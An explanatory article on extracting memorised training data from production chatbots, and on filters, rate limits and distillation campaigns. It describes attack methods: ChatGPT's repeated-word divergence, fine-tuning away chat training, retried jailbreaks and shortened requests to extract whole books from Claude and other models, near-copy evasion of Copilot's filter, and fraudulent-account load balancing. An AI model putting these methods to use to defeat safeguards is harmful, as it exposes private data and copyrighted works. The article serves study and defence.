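Developers first train a chatbot's base model on a huge collection of text, then train it further to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse some requests. This further training makes it harder to extract training data, because the chatbot answers the user's message instead of continuing it and may decline to recite a text.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, collected 50 million tokens from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, and found that 0.02% belonged to passages copied from the web. The figure was about forty times higher, at 0.85%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a sister model without the conversational training. By this test, ChatGPT leaked less than any other model they studied.

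They then found that a long, repetitive task could make ChatGPT stop responding conversationally and produce text resembling its training data. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was copied word for word. With this method, ChatGPT produced memorised text 150 times as often as in the first test and three times as often as the Instruct model, reversing the earlier result.

Nasr and colleagues suspect that long repetition acts like the marker that separates documents during training, after which a model ignores all earlier text and starts afresh. They found signs of this inside LLaMA 7B, but that model didn't leak training data when it stopped repeating, and the explanation remains a guess for ChatGPT.

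There is stronger evidence that chat training had hidden the passages without removing them. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from ChatGPT and gave both models the opening of each. ChatGPT completed 3.5% correctly, and the Instruct model completed 75%. ChatGPT had already produced all of these passages under the attack, so a tester who relied on the usual method of prompting with a passage's opening would have missed nearly all of them.

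About a hundred million people used ChatGPT every week at the time. A few outsiders noticed the odd behaviour in August 2023, but they didn't realise that the output contained training data.

### What $200 of queries recovered

OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues checked the outputs against a nine-terabyte collection of web text, which they merged from four public training datasets. They built a sorted index so that a program could look up any phrase quickly. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. To choose that length, they looked for chance overlaps in news articles written after the datasets were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

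With $200 of queries, the researchers confirmed more than 10,000 different passages of training data. The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 passages for the same $200, or less than a cent each. The longest passage ran to over 4,000 characters. The passages included poems, computer code, paragraphs from novels and the abstract of a scientific paper.

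The count is a minimum because the index covered only part of the web. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs and found 150, while the index contained only 70.

The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays, and found memorised examples in 16.9%. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal details, 85.8% contained genuine ones. These rates describe text produced under the attack and do not measure how often ChatGPT leaked such details in normal use.

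Estimating how much ChatGPT had memorised in total was harder. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. That assumes every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model produces some passages far more readily than others. Nasr and colleagues instead used the Good–Turing estimator, which in its simplest form is

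chance that the next passage is new ≈ passages seen exactly once / total sightings

Of the distinct passages recovered from ChatGPT, 93% appeared once and 4% appeared twice. If the remaining 3% appeared four times each, every 100 distinct passages would account for 113 appearances. The next memorised passage would then have a 93/113, or 82%, chance of being new, so the search was far from complete.

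Extending this calculation gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, but the researchers thought the true total was far higher. On GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, the estimate had settled only after 500 million extracted examples, and they had less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT followed the same curve as GPT-Neo, the total would be hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. This estimate is much less certain than the count of confirmed passages because it relies on the two models behaving alike.

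### OpenAI's filter and the flaw behind it

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, after the standard 90-day disclosure period. Around the time of publication, OpenAI began to block requests to repeat a word forever. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT flagged them as violations of its terms of service and content policy. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* pointed out that the terms prohibited only "automated or programmatic" extraction of data.

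The fix was incomplete at first. A journalist at The Decoder wrote in *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* that they could no longer trigger the behaviour through OpenAI's own API, but still got random text from the version of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure service. The journalist couldn't confirm that any of it was training data.

In January 2024, two engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox found that OpenAI's filter was too narrow. A variation on the blocked requests still worked on GPT-3.5 and also worked on GPT-4 (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024, *Bye Bye Bye*). Their GPT-3.5 example reproduced 112 tokens of a software manual, but in four separate pieces, each too short to meet the 50-token standard that Nasr and colleagues used. OpenAI nevertheless confirmed that both models had leaked training data. Dropbox reported the problem on 24 January, and OpenAI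 had widened the filter by 29 January.

Nasr and colleagues had predicted this sort of trouble in a blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. They distinguish an exploit, which is one way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes the attack possible. For example, a website might mishandle certain database commands typed into a form. Its owner can block inputs containing one particular command, but attackers can look for others until someone corrects the program itself. With ChatGPT, the exploit was the repetitive request, which a filter on repetition can block. The filter doesn't fix the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised a lot of text and could be pushed out of its conversational behaviour.

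Their later work supports this view. OpenAI let customers fine-tune its models, which means training them further on the customer's own examples. Nasr, Rando and colleagues used this service to undo the chat training, and the resulting model produced training data in more than 23% of attempts. They considered this attack harder to prevent, because OpenAI would have to significantly change a service that customers use for legitimate work. The repetition attack recovered only 23 passages from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for $113, or nearly $5 each, which is more than 600 times the price per passage on ChatGPT.

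### Measuring extraction when answers vary

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a training passage, having it choose the most likely token at every step and checking whether it completes the passage. Real services normally draw tokens at random, so a single test can miss a passage that the service would produce on a later attempt.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed a definition that takes this into account. A passage is *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if n independent attempts, each starting from the passage's opening, have a probability of at least p of producing the exact continuation at least once. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p_z, the formula for repeated attempts gives 1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p, and solving for n gives

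n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − p_z)

For a passage with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, p_z = 0.001. An even chance of extraction means p = 0.5, so the attacker needs

n ≥ ln(0.5) / ln(0.999) ≈ 692.8

which is 693 queries. A 99% chance takes 4,603.

A tester can discover this without sending 693 queries, because one pass through the model gives the probability of each token in the continuation, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole. Providers can therefore measure the risk with little compute. Outsiders have to sample answers instead once the API stops returning probabilities. The definition has remained in use, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts it to models that don't generate text strictly from left to right.

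Hayes and colleagues tested open models on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in their training data. The standard test, which always takes the model's first choice of token, extracted 1.3% of the emails from Pythia 2.8B. With enough random attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. For the larger Pythia 12B, it rose from 3.07% to 16.07%. In one example, the correct token was the model's second choice at a single position, so the standard test always failed, but a random attempt succeeded 16.2% of the time.

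The standard test can exaggerate the risk when an attacker has few attempts. When an email counted as extractable only if it was almost certain to appear (p = 0.999), an attacker needed about 170 attempts per email to match the standard test's result on Pythia 2.8B. With fewer than ten attempts, almost no emails qualified. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a provider could use a rate limit to keep attempts below the number an attacker needs.

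Enough random attempts might also produce a passage by luck, so the researchers ran the same test on emails the model had never seen. After 500,000 attempts per email, 0.3% of the unseen emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. Luck therefore explains only a small part of the result.

### Deduplication and differential privacy

Developers can also try to reduce memorisation during training. The simplest method is deduplication, or removing repeated text from the training data. Carlini and colleagues recommended it but warned that the usual methods were too coarse. OpenAI had already removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's data, but this did not remove links repeated within a single page.

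Deduplicating the training data did little to reduce extraction from later models. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of two Pythia models trained with and without deduplication. For the smaller model, deduplication lowered the estimated number of extractable sequences by about 5%, from 4.37 million to 4.15 million. For the larger model, the estimate stayed at 6.76 million. The share of output copied from the training data rose slightly for both models.

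Liu, Evans and Xiong, in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, suggest that careless deduplication could even make some text easier to extract. They found that both repetitive boilerplate and highly distinctive text were easy to extract, and removing near-copies of a passage can make the remaining copy more distinctive. They infer this from the kinds of text that leaked and did not test it by retraining a model.

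Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The developer adds random noise during training, so that including or leaving out any one record has little effect on the finished model. In its basic form, the guarantee is

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)

for every possible result, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. Carlini and colleagues noted that the noise makes models less accurate and slower to train. It is also unclear what counts as one record on the web, since a person's phone number may appear on several pages.

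Liu, Evans and Xiong raise the more basic objection that differential privacy limits how much a training record changes the model's behaviour, whereas extraction depends on how likely the model is to produce a passage. Suppose a model would complete a famous passage correctly 40% of the time even without one particular copy in its training data. Adding that copy changes almost nothing, so the privacy guarantee can hold, yet two attempts have a 64% chance of extracting the passage. Conversely, if training on a passage raises its probability from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁹, the millionfold increase may reveal that the passage was in the training data, but an attacker would still need about 690 million attempts for an even chance of obtaining it.

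Their own measure is instead based on the number of attempts, expressed in bits. A service is *(l, b)-inextractable* if every protected sequence of l tokens has at least b bits of protection, so the service's rating is that of its least protected passage.

To estimate b, Liu, Evans and Xiong assume that the attacker can choose the best sampling settings for every token. If the correct token is the model's r-th choice, the attacker can exclude everything ranked below it. At least r − 1 of the remaining tokens are as likely as the correct one or likelier, so its probability is at most 1/r. Multiplying these limits over the passage gives

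p_z ≤ 1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/r_l

If the correct token comes second at ten positions in a passage and first everywhere else, the limit is 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024, and the passage has ten bits of protection. This limit is deliberately pessimistic, because no real attacker knows the ranks in advance.

Protection can be up to log₂ M bits weaker against an attacker who would accept any of M protected passages than against one who wants a particular passage. If each of a million passages has 30 bits of protection, an attacker who would accept any of them may face only about 10 bits.

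Liu, Evans and Xiong used this measure to compare defences on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. At b = 32, or about 4.3 billion attempts, 20% of the protected passages were extractable. Instruction training and an extra round of training to discourage word-for-word copying reduced this to 0.4%. Adding limits on the API reduced it further, to 0.03%.

That last result is hard to interpret as evidence for rate limits. The paper describes the API limit as a cap on how many token probabilities the customer can see, but in the graph it cites as support, the number of attempts varies. The thirteenfold reduction therefore can't be attributed to a limit on queries alone.

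Some of the fall from 20% to 0.4% may be memorised text that the test can no longer extract. The estimate assumes that the text preceding a passage is the best prompt for extracting it. This was true of the prompts compared on GPT-2, which has no chat training, but not of ChatGPT in 2023, which completed only 3.5% of passages from their openings after producing all of them under a different prompt.

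Differential privacy helped less. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails, adding noise during training, fewer passages were extractable. But strengthening the privacy setting didn't reduce the share of extractable passages by several orders of magnitude, especially for sequences of only ten tokens.

### When a rate limit protects training data

Whether a rate limit protects a passage depends mainly on the probability the model assigns to each token, because small differences multiply over the length of the passage. The table below shows this for a 50-token continuation, assuming that every token has the same probability and the attacker already has the opening. The times are illustrative calculations based on Anthropic's limit of 4,000 requests a minute, not measurements of Claude.

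| Probability of each correct token | Chance per attempt | Queries for an even chance | Time for one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 1 | Under a second |
| 95% | 7.7% | 9 | Under a second |
| 87% | 0.095% | About 730 | 11 seconds |
| 80% | 0.0014% | About 49,000 | 12 minutes |
| 70% | 0.0000018% | About 39 million | 6.7 days |
| 50% | About 10⁻¹⁵ | About 8 × 10¹⁴ | About 370,000 years |

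No usable rate limit protects the passages in the first two rows. A provider would have to cut customers off after fewer than nine requests, and even then the passage in the first row would leak. A passage whose tokens each have a probability of one half is safe under any limit, and even fifty accounts would need more than 7,000 years to extract it.

Limits matter for the passages in between. At the earlier assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, Anthropic's $500 monthly cap allows a million answers of 50 tokens. That gives an even chance of extracting any passage whose tokens the model assigns an average probability of about 75% or more. Cutting the allowance to 1,000 answers raises this threshold only to about 86%. That cut protects a fairly narrow band of passages and would make the service useless to most customers. An attacker with fifty accounts, each with the full allowance,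 lowers the threshold to about 70%.

These figures concern an attacker who wants a particular passage. The ChatGPT attack collected any training data the model produced, and most of the passages it recovered appeared only once, so a cap on repeated requests for the same passage would have achieved little. The total amount of output mattered more. At the price Nasr and colleagues quoted for the Instruct model, $200 bought 100 million tokens. At Anthropic's limit of 400,000 output tokens a minute, one account could receive that many tokens in a little over four hours.

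## Filters that block copied text, from GitHub Copilot to whole books

A rate limit slows the collection of any memorised text. A provider can instead compare each answer with the material it wants to protect and block the answers that match. GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, has documented such a filter for Copilot, its assistant that suggests code as a programmer types.

### Copilot's filter for public code

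Copilot's model learned from public code, much of which has licence conditions such as crediting the author. In an early study of how often Copilot recited that code, GitHub (2021) found no significant overlap in most suggestions, but an automatic check flagged 473 cases for closer review.

In June 2022 GitHub let programmers block Copilot suggestions that match public code. The filter compares each suggestion and the code around it with an index of public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) gives the threshold for a match as 150 characters, ignoring spaces and line breaks. According to GitHub's documentation, less than 1% of suggestions typically match.

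The threshold is a compromise, because a much lower one would block ordinary code that many programmers write the same way, and a much higher one would let whole functions through. The index excludes private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub, and GitHub notes that some Copilot products have no blocking mode.

Another drawback of blocking is that the programmer doesn't learn where the code came from. In August 2023, GitHub (2023) began testing a version that can show a matching suggestion along with every repository that contains it, so the programmer can check the licence and credit the author. Programmers can still choose to block matches.

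### Checking every token with a Bloom filter

GitHub has not published its exact algorithm. To study this kind of defence, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter called MemFree. Discarding a finished answer can leave the user with nothing, because a model that has memorised a passage firmly will produce it again on the next try. MemFree steps in while the model is still writing:

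1. The model proposes its next token.
2. The software joins that token to the nine before it and checks whether the ten-token sequence occurs in the training data.
3. If it does, the software sets the token's probability to zero, and the model picks another.
4. If it doesn't, the software adds the token to the answer and moves on.

The model can therefore copy nine tokens in a row but never ten.

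MemFree has to check phrases quickly against training data that may run to terabytes, so it uses a Bloom filter, which records whether a phrase is in a collection without storing the phrase itself. The filter consists of a row of bits, all 0 at first, and a few hash functions, which are formulas that each turn a phrase into a position in the row. The software adds a phrase by setting the bits at its positions to 1, and looks up a phrase by checking the bits at its positions. If any of them is 0, the phrase was never added.

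This example uses a row of ten bits, numbered 0 to 9, and two hash functions. The software stores the first two phrases below, then looks up all four.

| Phrase | Positions | Stored? | Result of the lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat | 2 and 7 | Yes | Match |
| on the mat | 4 and 7 | Yes | Match |
| the cat slept | 2 and 5 | No | No match, because bit 5 is 0 |
| a dog barked | 2 and 4 | No | False match |

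The last phrase matches by accident, since the two stored phrases happened to set both of its bits. A copy filter built this way therefore sometimes blocks text that isn't in the collection, but it never lets a stored sequence through, because storing more phrases never turns a 1 back into a 0.

The more bits in the row, the rarer the false matches. For N stored sequences and a false positive rate f, the filter needs

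m = −N ln f / (ln 2)²

bits. At f = 1% that comes to about 9.6 bits per sequence, however long the sequences are. Ippolito and colleagues worked with the Pile, a public training set of about 800 gigabytes, and stored only the ten-token sequences that occurred at least ten times. Their filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, enough for about 1.3 billion sequences. Storing every sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Ten thousand lookups took a twentieth of a second on one processor core.

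The filter reduced the number of test passages that GPT-Neo 6B reproduced word for word from more than 12,000 to four. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so the researchers had never stored them in the filter, and its one-sided guarantee covers only stored text.

To see how the filter might affect honest users, Ippolito and colleagues ran it over the reference answers for standard language tasks. In a set of summaries of American bills, 89% contained at least one blocked sequence, often the official name of a law, although only 3% of sequences were blocked. In one Russian task the filter would have blocked 43% of sequences. GPT-Neo's vocabulary suits English and splits words in other languages into many tokens, so ten tokens may cover only a short phrase. These are worst cases, since a model can usually word an answer differently. A provider could also reduce the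 blocking by matching longer sequences or exempting texts that anyone may quote, such as laws.

### Near copies

A model can satisfy MemFree by changing one token in every ten. Ippolito and colleagues found that when GPT-Neo could not write the exact continuation, it sometimes made a change a reader would hardly notice, such as misspelling a word, altering the punctuation or replacing "and" with "&", and then carried on with the memorised passage.

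They measured near copies with BLEU, a score from machine translation that compares two texts by the sequences of one to four words they share. Identical texts score 1, and the researchers counted anything above 0.75 as a near copy, a threshold they chose by reading examples. By that definition, unfiltered models produced up to twice as many copies as a search for exact matches found, so a perfect exact-match filter could miss up to half of them. The researchers warn that their definition may count too many passages or too few, and a human judge might not call every one of them a copy.

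Copilot's filter had the same flaw. Ippolito and colleagues tested it on a famous function from the computer game *Quake* that quickly calculates an inverse square root. The filter blocked the original function. When the code around the request followed a slightly different style, Copilot produced the same function with French variable names, and the filter did not block it. Even without restyling, Copilot's output passed the filter through changed capitals, small mistakes and altered spacing, although GitHub described the filter as ignoring spacing.

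The researchers sent their paper to GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it. A developer can close any one of these gaps, for instance by ignoring capitalisation, but cannot list every style in which a capable model might rewrite a passage. Ippolito and colleagues suggest borrowing the looser matching used in plagiarism detection. The problem also goes beyond small edits to short passages. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that a model can sometimes produce a near-verbatim copy of a work that researchers cannot extract word for word.

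### Refusals that reveal the training data

A filter built from the training data can also leak that data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to infer whether a sequence was in the data. If the system never writes a sequence from its training data, then anything it does write was not in the data. An attacker can also infer, with nearly as much certainty, that a sequence was in the data by setting up a request so that the model would almost certainly write it next. If the system writes something else, the filter has probably blocked the sequence.

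The researchers tried this on Copilot, using dated changes to a popular open-source project. With the filter switched on, Copilot could write all the code that programmers had added after October 2021, so GitHub had probably stopped collecting training data around then. Other OpenAI models of the time had the same cut-off date. The results for earlier code were less clear, and the method wrongly classed several changes as absent from the training data.

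In their second experiment, the researchers simulated a filter for GPT-Neo and added 1,000 private keys to it, the secret files people use to log in to servers. GPT-Neo had never trained on these keys, so it could not have memorised them. By testing one possible token after another, the researchers still recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. At Anthropic's limit of 4,000 requests a minute, that would take 85 minutes. Differential privacy would not have helped, because its guarantee covers the model's training and not a filter added afterwards.

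This was a proof of concept. Debenedetti and colleagues knew of only one widely deployed filter that covered a whole training set, Copilot's. The leak also matters only if the filter contains something secret. An index of public repositories would reveal little, since anyone can already search them. Putting private emails or medical records into such a filter to protect them would be far more dangerous.

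A provider must pool queries from different customers to catch an attacker with many accounts, but defences that do this have a related weakness in that they can reveal what other customers sent. Debenedetti and colleagues tested one that protects image classifiers by rejecting any picture that closely resembles an earlier one, whoever sent it. They submitted 2,000 pictures and identified without error the 1,000 that other users had already sent.

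### Whole books from four commercial models

Copilot's filter looks for a stretch of about 150 characters, whereas a novel runs to hundreds of thousands. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether the safeguards on commercial chatbots would stop someone recovering a book piece by piece. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them under US copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

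The researchers gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue the text. If the reply roughly matched the book's next words, they kept asking for more until the model refused, reached an ending or used up the query budget. They supplied no further text from the book. Gemini and Grok complied at once. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak that sends randomly altered versions of the same request until one works.

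Scoring the results took some care, because a model can write a plausible wizard story without having memorised one. A program looked for passages that matched the book in the right order. It joined fragments separated by no more than a few words, and then dropped any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The share of the book recovered is

matching words in the remaining passages / words in the book

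The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. These were the extreme cases, and most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily. But even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok produced was about 3,700 words.

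As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could continue it. That result and the length of the passages leave memorisation as the only plausible explanation.

The safeguards failed in different ways. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to a page about its protection against reciting copyrighted material, but Ahmed and colleagues found settings and wording that largely avoided this. Grok refused only once, partway through *1984*. After the jailbreak, Claude's refusals depended on the length of each answer, and the researchers could avoid them by asking for less text at a time. This suggests that the safeguard checked each answer separately and so did not detect that 480 answers together made up a book.

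GPT-4.1 resisted extraction best, always refusing to continue at some point. With *Harry Potter*, it stopped at the end of the first chapter. But its refusals were inconsistent, and the same request could succeed after a delay. The researchers recovered more text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, so the 4% figure understates what GPT-4.1 had memorised. They tuned the settings separately for each model and warn against using the figures to rank the companies.

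The jailbreak of Claude took 258 attempts. If that number is typical, each attempt had about a 0.4% chance of success, though one run gives only a rough estimate of that rate. At that rate, suspending an account after ten attempts would have cut the attacker's chance to about 4% per account. Such a limit would not have protected Gemini or Grok, which the attacker did not need to jailbreak.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report; the paper mentions no acknowledgement from xAI, which makes Grok. By 29 November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat service, but nothing links the removal to the disclosure. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

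The result matters more as evidence about the models than as a way to pirate novels, since an imperfect copy cost $120. Heikkilä (2026) wrote in *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data* that such studies raise new questions about the AI industry's claim that its models do not store copyrighted works.

### A disputed result from fine-tuning

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a later study covering 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, reported extracting even more. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to turn a plot summary back into the author's own prose, then gave them summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning. The models reportedly reproduced up to 85–90% of some of these books, including single passages of more than 460 words. The fine-tuning also got around the output filters and other safeguards that AI companies had told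 courts they relied on.

Cooper (2026), a lead researcher on the earlier book study, argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the headline figure is invalid. The study behind it counted any match of five words or more, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The models wrote 100 versions of every excerpt, about a hundred times the length of the book in total, and a five-word match counted wherever in the book it fell. With that much text, common phrases will match by chance. The summaries also often contained phrases from the book. The study removed the overlaps of five words or more, but a detailed summary can still lead a model towards the original wording.

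The study partly addresses this. Models fine-tuned on synthetic text instead of novels yielded almost nothing, so something about training on real novels made a difference. But those models had not learned to write like a novelist either. The study lacks a control like the one Ahmed and colleagues used, a book the models could not have seen, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is memorised text. Cooper accepts the passages of hundreds of words as genuine extraction, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could bring out huge amounts of memorised text.

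### Accidental copying

Most of these tests involved people trying to extract text. Copied text also reaches customers, most of whom are not trying to extract it and may not want it. Heise online's *Autocomplete* cites a 2024 ETH Zurich study in which up to 15% of the output of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta matched text already on the internet.

Even an imperfect filter is useful to these customers. MemFree cut exact copies from more than 12,000 to four in a test that prompted the model with the openings of training passages, which made copying far more likely than in ordinary use. In most answers it changed fewer than five tokens in fifty. The text also became less similar to the original overall, so MemFree did more than turn exact copies into near copies. If 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code, a team that receives 10,000 suggestions a month can expect about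 100 matches. A filter that stopped only half of them would spare the team 50 possible licence problems a month, and nobody on the team has a reason to disguise the remaining matches.

### What courts have said about filters

Whether a filter is a sufficient legal defence depends on whether the infringement lies in the output or in the model itself. In June 2025, two US judges ruled, in separate cases against Anthropic and Meta, that training on books can be fair use, within limits. As Ahmed and colleagues note, both judges remarked that the plaintiffs had not brought compelling evidence of models reproducing their books. If a case depends on such evidence, a filter that blocks copied text helps the defendant.

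Output filters help much less in Germany. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court found two acts of reproduction, one when the model memorised the lyrics and another when it delivered them to a user. SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) reports that OpenAI may neither keep the lyrics in the model nor reproduce them in ChatGPT's answers. An output filter addresses only the reproduction in answers. To comply with the ban on keeping the lyrics in the model, a company would need a licence or a model that no longer contains them.

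The court also found infringement in a passage of only 15 words and refused OpenAI a grace period to make changes, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI loses German copyright lawsuit over song lyrics reproduction*. A filter set to the researchers' 50-token standard would let a passage that short through. MemFree's ten-token limit would block an exact copy, but it would also block the names of many laws.

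The same court went further on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won a case against the music generator Suno over songs including "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", as ntv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reported. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists separate infringements in training the model, in the songs it had memorised, in offering it to the public and in its output. It adds that the ruling contradicts a British court's decision, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty, that a model does not hold copies of its training data. The German position may still change, because OpenAI has appealed in the lyrics case, which Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court.

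## The distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT and Gemini

A filter against copied text needs an original to compare each answer with. Distillation provides no such original, because the teacher model writes every answer afresh, and any single answer could have gone to an honest customer. The signs of copying are who sends the requests, how many they send and for what purpose. During 2026, American AI companies, and then the American government, published what they had seen of this copying.

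### The disclosures of February 2026

Google and OpenAI were the first to report such campaigns, on 12 February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini write out its full reasoning trace, which Google normally summarises for users. The range of questions suggested that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the traces. It named no company and attributed such attempts to researchers and private firms around the world.

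In a letter to the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through outside routing services, which hid the source of the requests. It said DeepSeek staff had also written code to collect answers automatically. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that the letter suggested distillation had continued despite OpenAI's efforts to block it.

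The most detailed report was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese developers.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
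| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product roadmap |

"Agentic" here means working through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser.

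These requests could feed more than one stage of training. Some of Claude's answers gave a student model examples to imitate. DeepSeek also had Claude mark answers against a list of criteria, which helps with reinforcement learning. In that method, a model attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts to score higher, so a student can benefit from Claude's scores without seeing any text Claude wrote. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its models to steer away from those subjects.

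Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### Why limits on each account failed

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic now allows 4,000 requests a minute on its lowest standard tier, so one account could send 670 in about ten seconds.

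The exchanges were probably long. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That is 6 to 17 million tokens per account. Even if all of them were output tokens, an account could have received its share in 16 to 42 minutes under today's limit of 400,000 output tokens a minute. At the earlier assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each account would have been billed $63 to $167, well below the $500 monthly cap.

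A rate limit low enough to reduce the campaigns substantially would also have restricted other users. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but if they took a month, the average account made 22 requests a day. To halve the total, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to 11 requests a day, and a programmer can easily send Claude that many in an hour.

Some accounts were much busier than the average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or between 3,400 and 34,000 per account. Even 34,000 requests take less than nine minutes at the maximum rate.

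The copiers could also use accounts supplied by resellers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so resellers known as transfer stations provide access. They gather accounts, often under false details, and pass their customers' requests through servers elsewhere, many of them in Hong Kong and Singapore. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access had made more than 50,000 sales. Many of the customers only want help with coding or translation, and their traffic helps hide the distillation. One network that Anthropic investigated ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

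When Anthropic closes an account, the network replaces it. CloseAI, a large Chinese reseller, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. If an account costs c dollars to set up and makes q exchanges before the provider closes it, bans add

c / q

dollars to the price of each exchange. Suppose, purely for illustration, that c is $5. At 670 exchanges per account, bans add three-quarters of a cent to each exchange, or about $120,000 over all 16 million. If identity checks raised c to $50 and faster detection cut q to 67, the same data would cost an extra $12 million. The two measures multiply each other's effect, so a provider gains a good deal even from checks that determined fraudsters can pass.

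### How providers link the accounts

Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts partly because they shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and kept the same timing. Anthropic took this for load balancing, which means spreading work evenly over many accounts so that none reaches its rate limit. This gets around the limit, but the evenness is itself unusual, because unrelated customers don't speed up and slow down together.

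The prompts were also repetitive. Anthropic gives an example of a type it saw often, an ordinary request for careful, well-supported data analysis. One such request wouldn't be suspicious, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set.

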